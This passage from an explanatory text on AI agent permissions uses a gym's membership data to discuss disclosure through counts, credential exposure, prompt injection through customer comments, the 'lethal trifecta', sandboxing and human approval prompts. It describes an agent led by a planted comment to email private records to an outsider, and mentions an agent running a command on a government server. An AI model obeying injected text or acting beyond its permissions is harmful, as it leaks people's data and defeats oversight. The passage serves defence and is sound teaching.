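Read-only access stops an agent from changing or deleting records, but not from disclosing what they contain. Even a count can reveal something about a person. In the gym's table of ten customers, only one had a free trial. If an agent reports that one trial customer cancelled in March, anyone who knows who had the trial will learn that he left.

The gym could suppress any count below five, as publishers of official statistics often do with small numbers. But the answer to the manager's question about lost customers was four, so the rule would have hidden it from her. The rule makes more sense for figures shared outside the gym than for figures shown to staff who are already entitled to see the records.

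Passwords and access keys differ from other data because reading them can let an agent do more than read. An account that can read a folder of passwords is therefore not really read-only. This is why the credentials on the Medicare server mattered more than the aggregate statistics beside them.

Text that an agent retrieves can also change what it does. A language model receives both the user's request and the documents it fetches as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. If a web page or a customer's email contains a command, the model may follow it, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. Someone may have planted the command deliberately, and the user may never see it.

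Even a simple question about data can be risky if the agent has to read text written by strangers. Suppose a gym's agent reads customer feedback to count complaints about the showers. If the agent can also read membership records and send email, a comment containing malicious instructions could cause it to email those records to an outsider. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft.

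The general defence is to keep untrusted text away from the power to act. The gym could split the job in two:

1. One model reads the comments. It has no tools and no access to other records, and ordinary software accepts only a category from it for each comment, such as "showers", "staff" or "other".
2. A separate program counts the categories and produces the report. It never sees the comments.

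A hostile comment could still cause the system to put it in the wrong category, which would make the count slightly wrong. It could not cause the system to send an email, because no part of the system that reads it can send one. The drawback is that the manager gets only categories, so she has to open the comments herself to learn that the complaint is about cold water.

Telling the model to ignore commands in the documents helps a little, but the model may still follow those commands instead of that instruction.

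### What narrow permissions cost

Restrictions can also remove useful information. The view above leaves out the date of each customer's last visit, so an agent limited to it could not have noticed that customers stop coming to the gym well before they cancel.

Research on the open web is even harder to restrict. OpenAI wanted a model that could find statistics wherever governments publish them, so limiting it to three approved websites would have defeated the purpose. OpenAI could instead have given the model a large copy of public web pages and no live connection. The model would have missed recent figures and interactive tools, but that seems an acceptable loss for training.

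People also work around permissions that are too narrow. If a clerk has to wait two days for access to one more column, she may borrow a colleague's login, which has access to everything. The gym should make it easy to request specific extra access that expires automatically.

Many products handle this problem by giving the agent broad powers and having it ask a person before each risky step. This keeps the agent useful, but it relies on the person to read what she approves. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

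Like a low override rate, that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But careful review is hard under these conditions. Suppose an agent asks 80 times a day and one request in 400 would do damage. The user sees a harmful request about once a week, after hundreds of harmless ones. Reviewing each request for two minutes would take her 2 hours and 40 minutes a day, and she probably started using the agent to save time.

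Permissions can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to a *sandbox*, an enclosed area with limits on files and network connections, cut the number of prompts its own staff saw by 84 per cent. The agent no longer had to ask about steps that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. In the example above, the same cut would reduce 80 prompts to about 13, which would take 26 minutes at two minutes each. If the sandbox removed only harmless requests, about one in 64 of the remaining prompts would be harmful, so the user would have more reason to read them.

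### Where to put the human checks

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose a more general approach in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) for agents that pass work to other agents as well as to people. They would let low-stakes, predictable steps proceed without interruption and demand more of the person when the stakes or uncertainty rise, for example by requiring her to justify an approval. They want to avoid both constant alarms and unthinking approvals.

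They also suggest dividing a task into parts whose results someone can verify. "Sort out our membership records" is too vague to check. An agent could instead list customers with no end date, and a clerk could check the list against the table. The agent could then draft corrections, and the clerk could check those against the signed cancellation forms. The manager would need to approve only the corrections, because making the list doesn't change any records.

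They would have an agent that hands part of a job to another agent pass on only the permissions that part requires. The agent that compiles the gym's list would get only the view of membership dates, even if the agent that assigned the work could read the whole table. Otherwise, every agent in a long chain could end up with the first agent's permissions.

This framework is untested, and it depends on someone recognising in advance which steps are risky. OpenAI might well have classed a question about spending on skin medicines as low-stakes and let the agent proceed. A check triggered by what the agent does would have worked better than one based on the task's description. An agent needs no approval to look up a published table, but if it tries to run a command on a government server, it should be stopped until a person has reviewed the command, however harmless the original question was.
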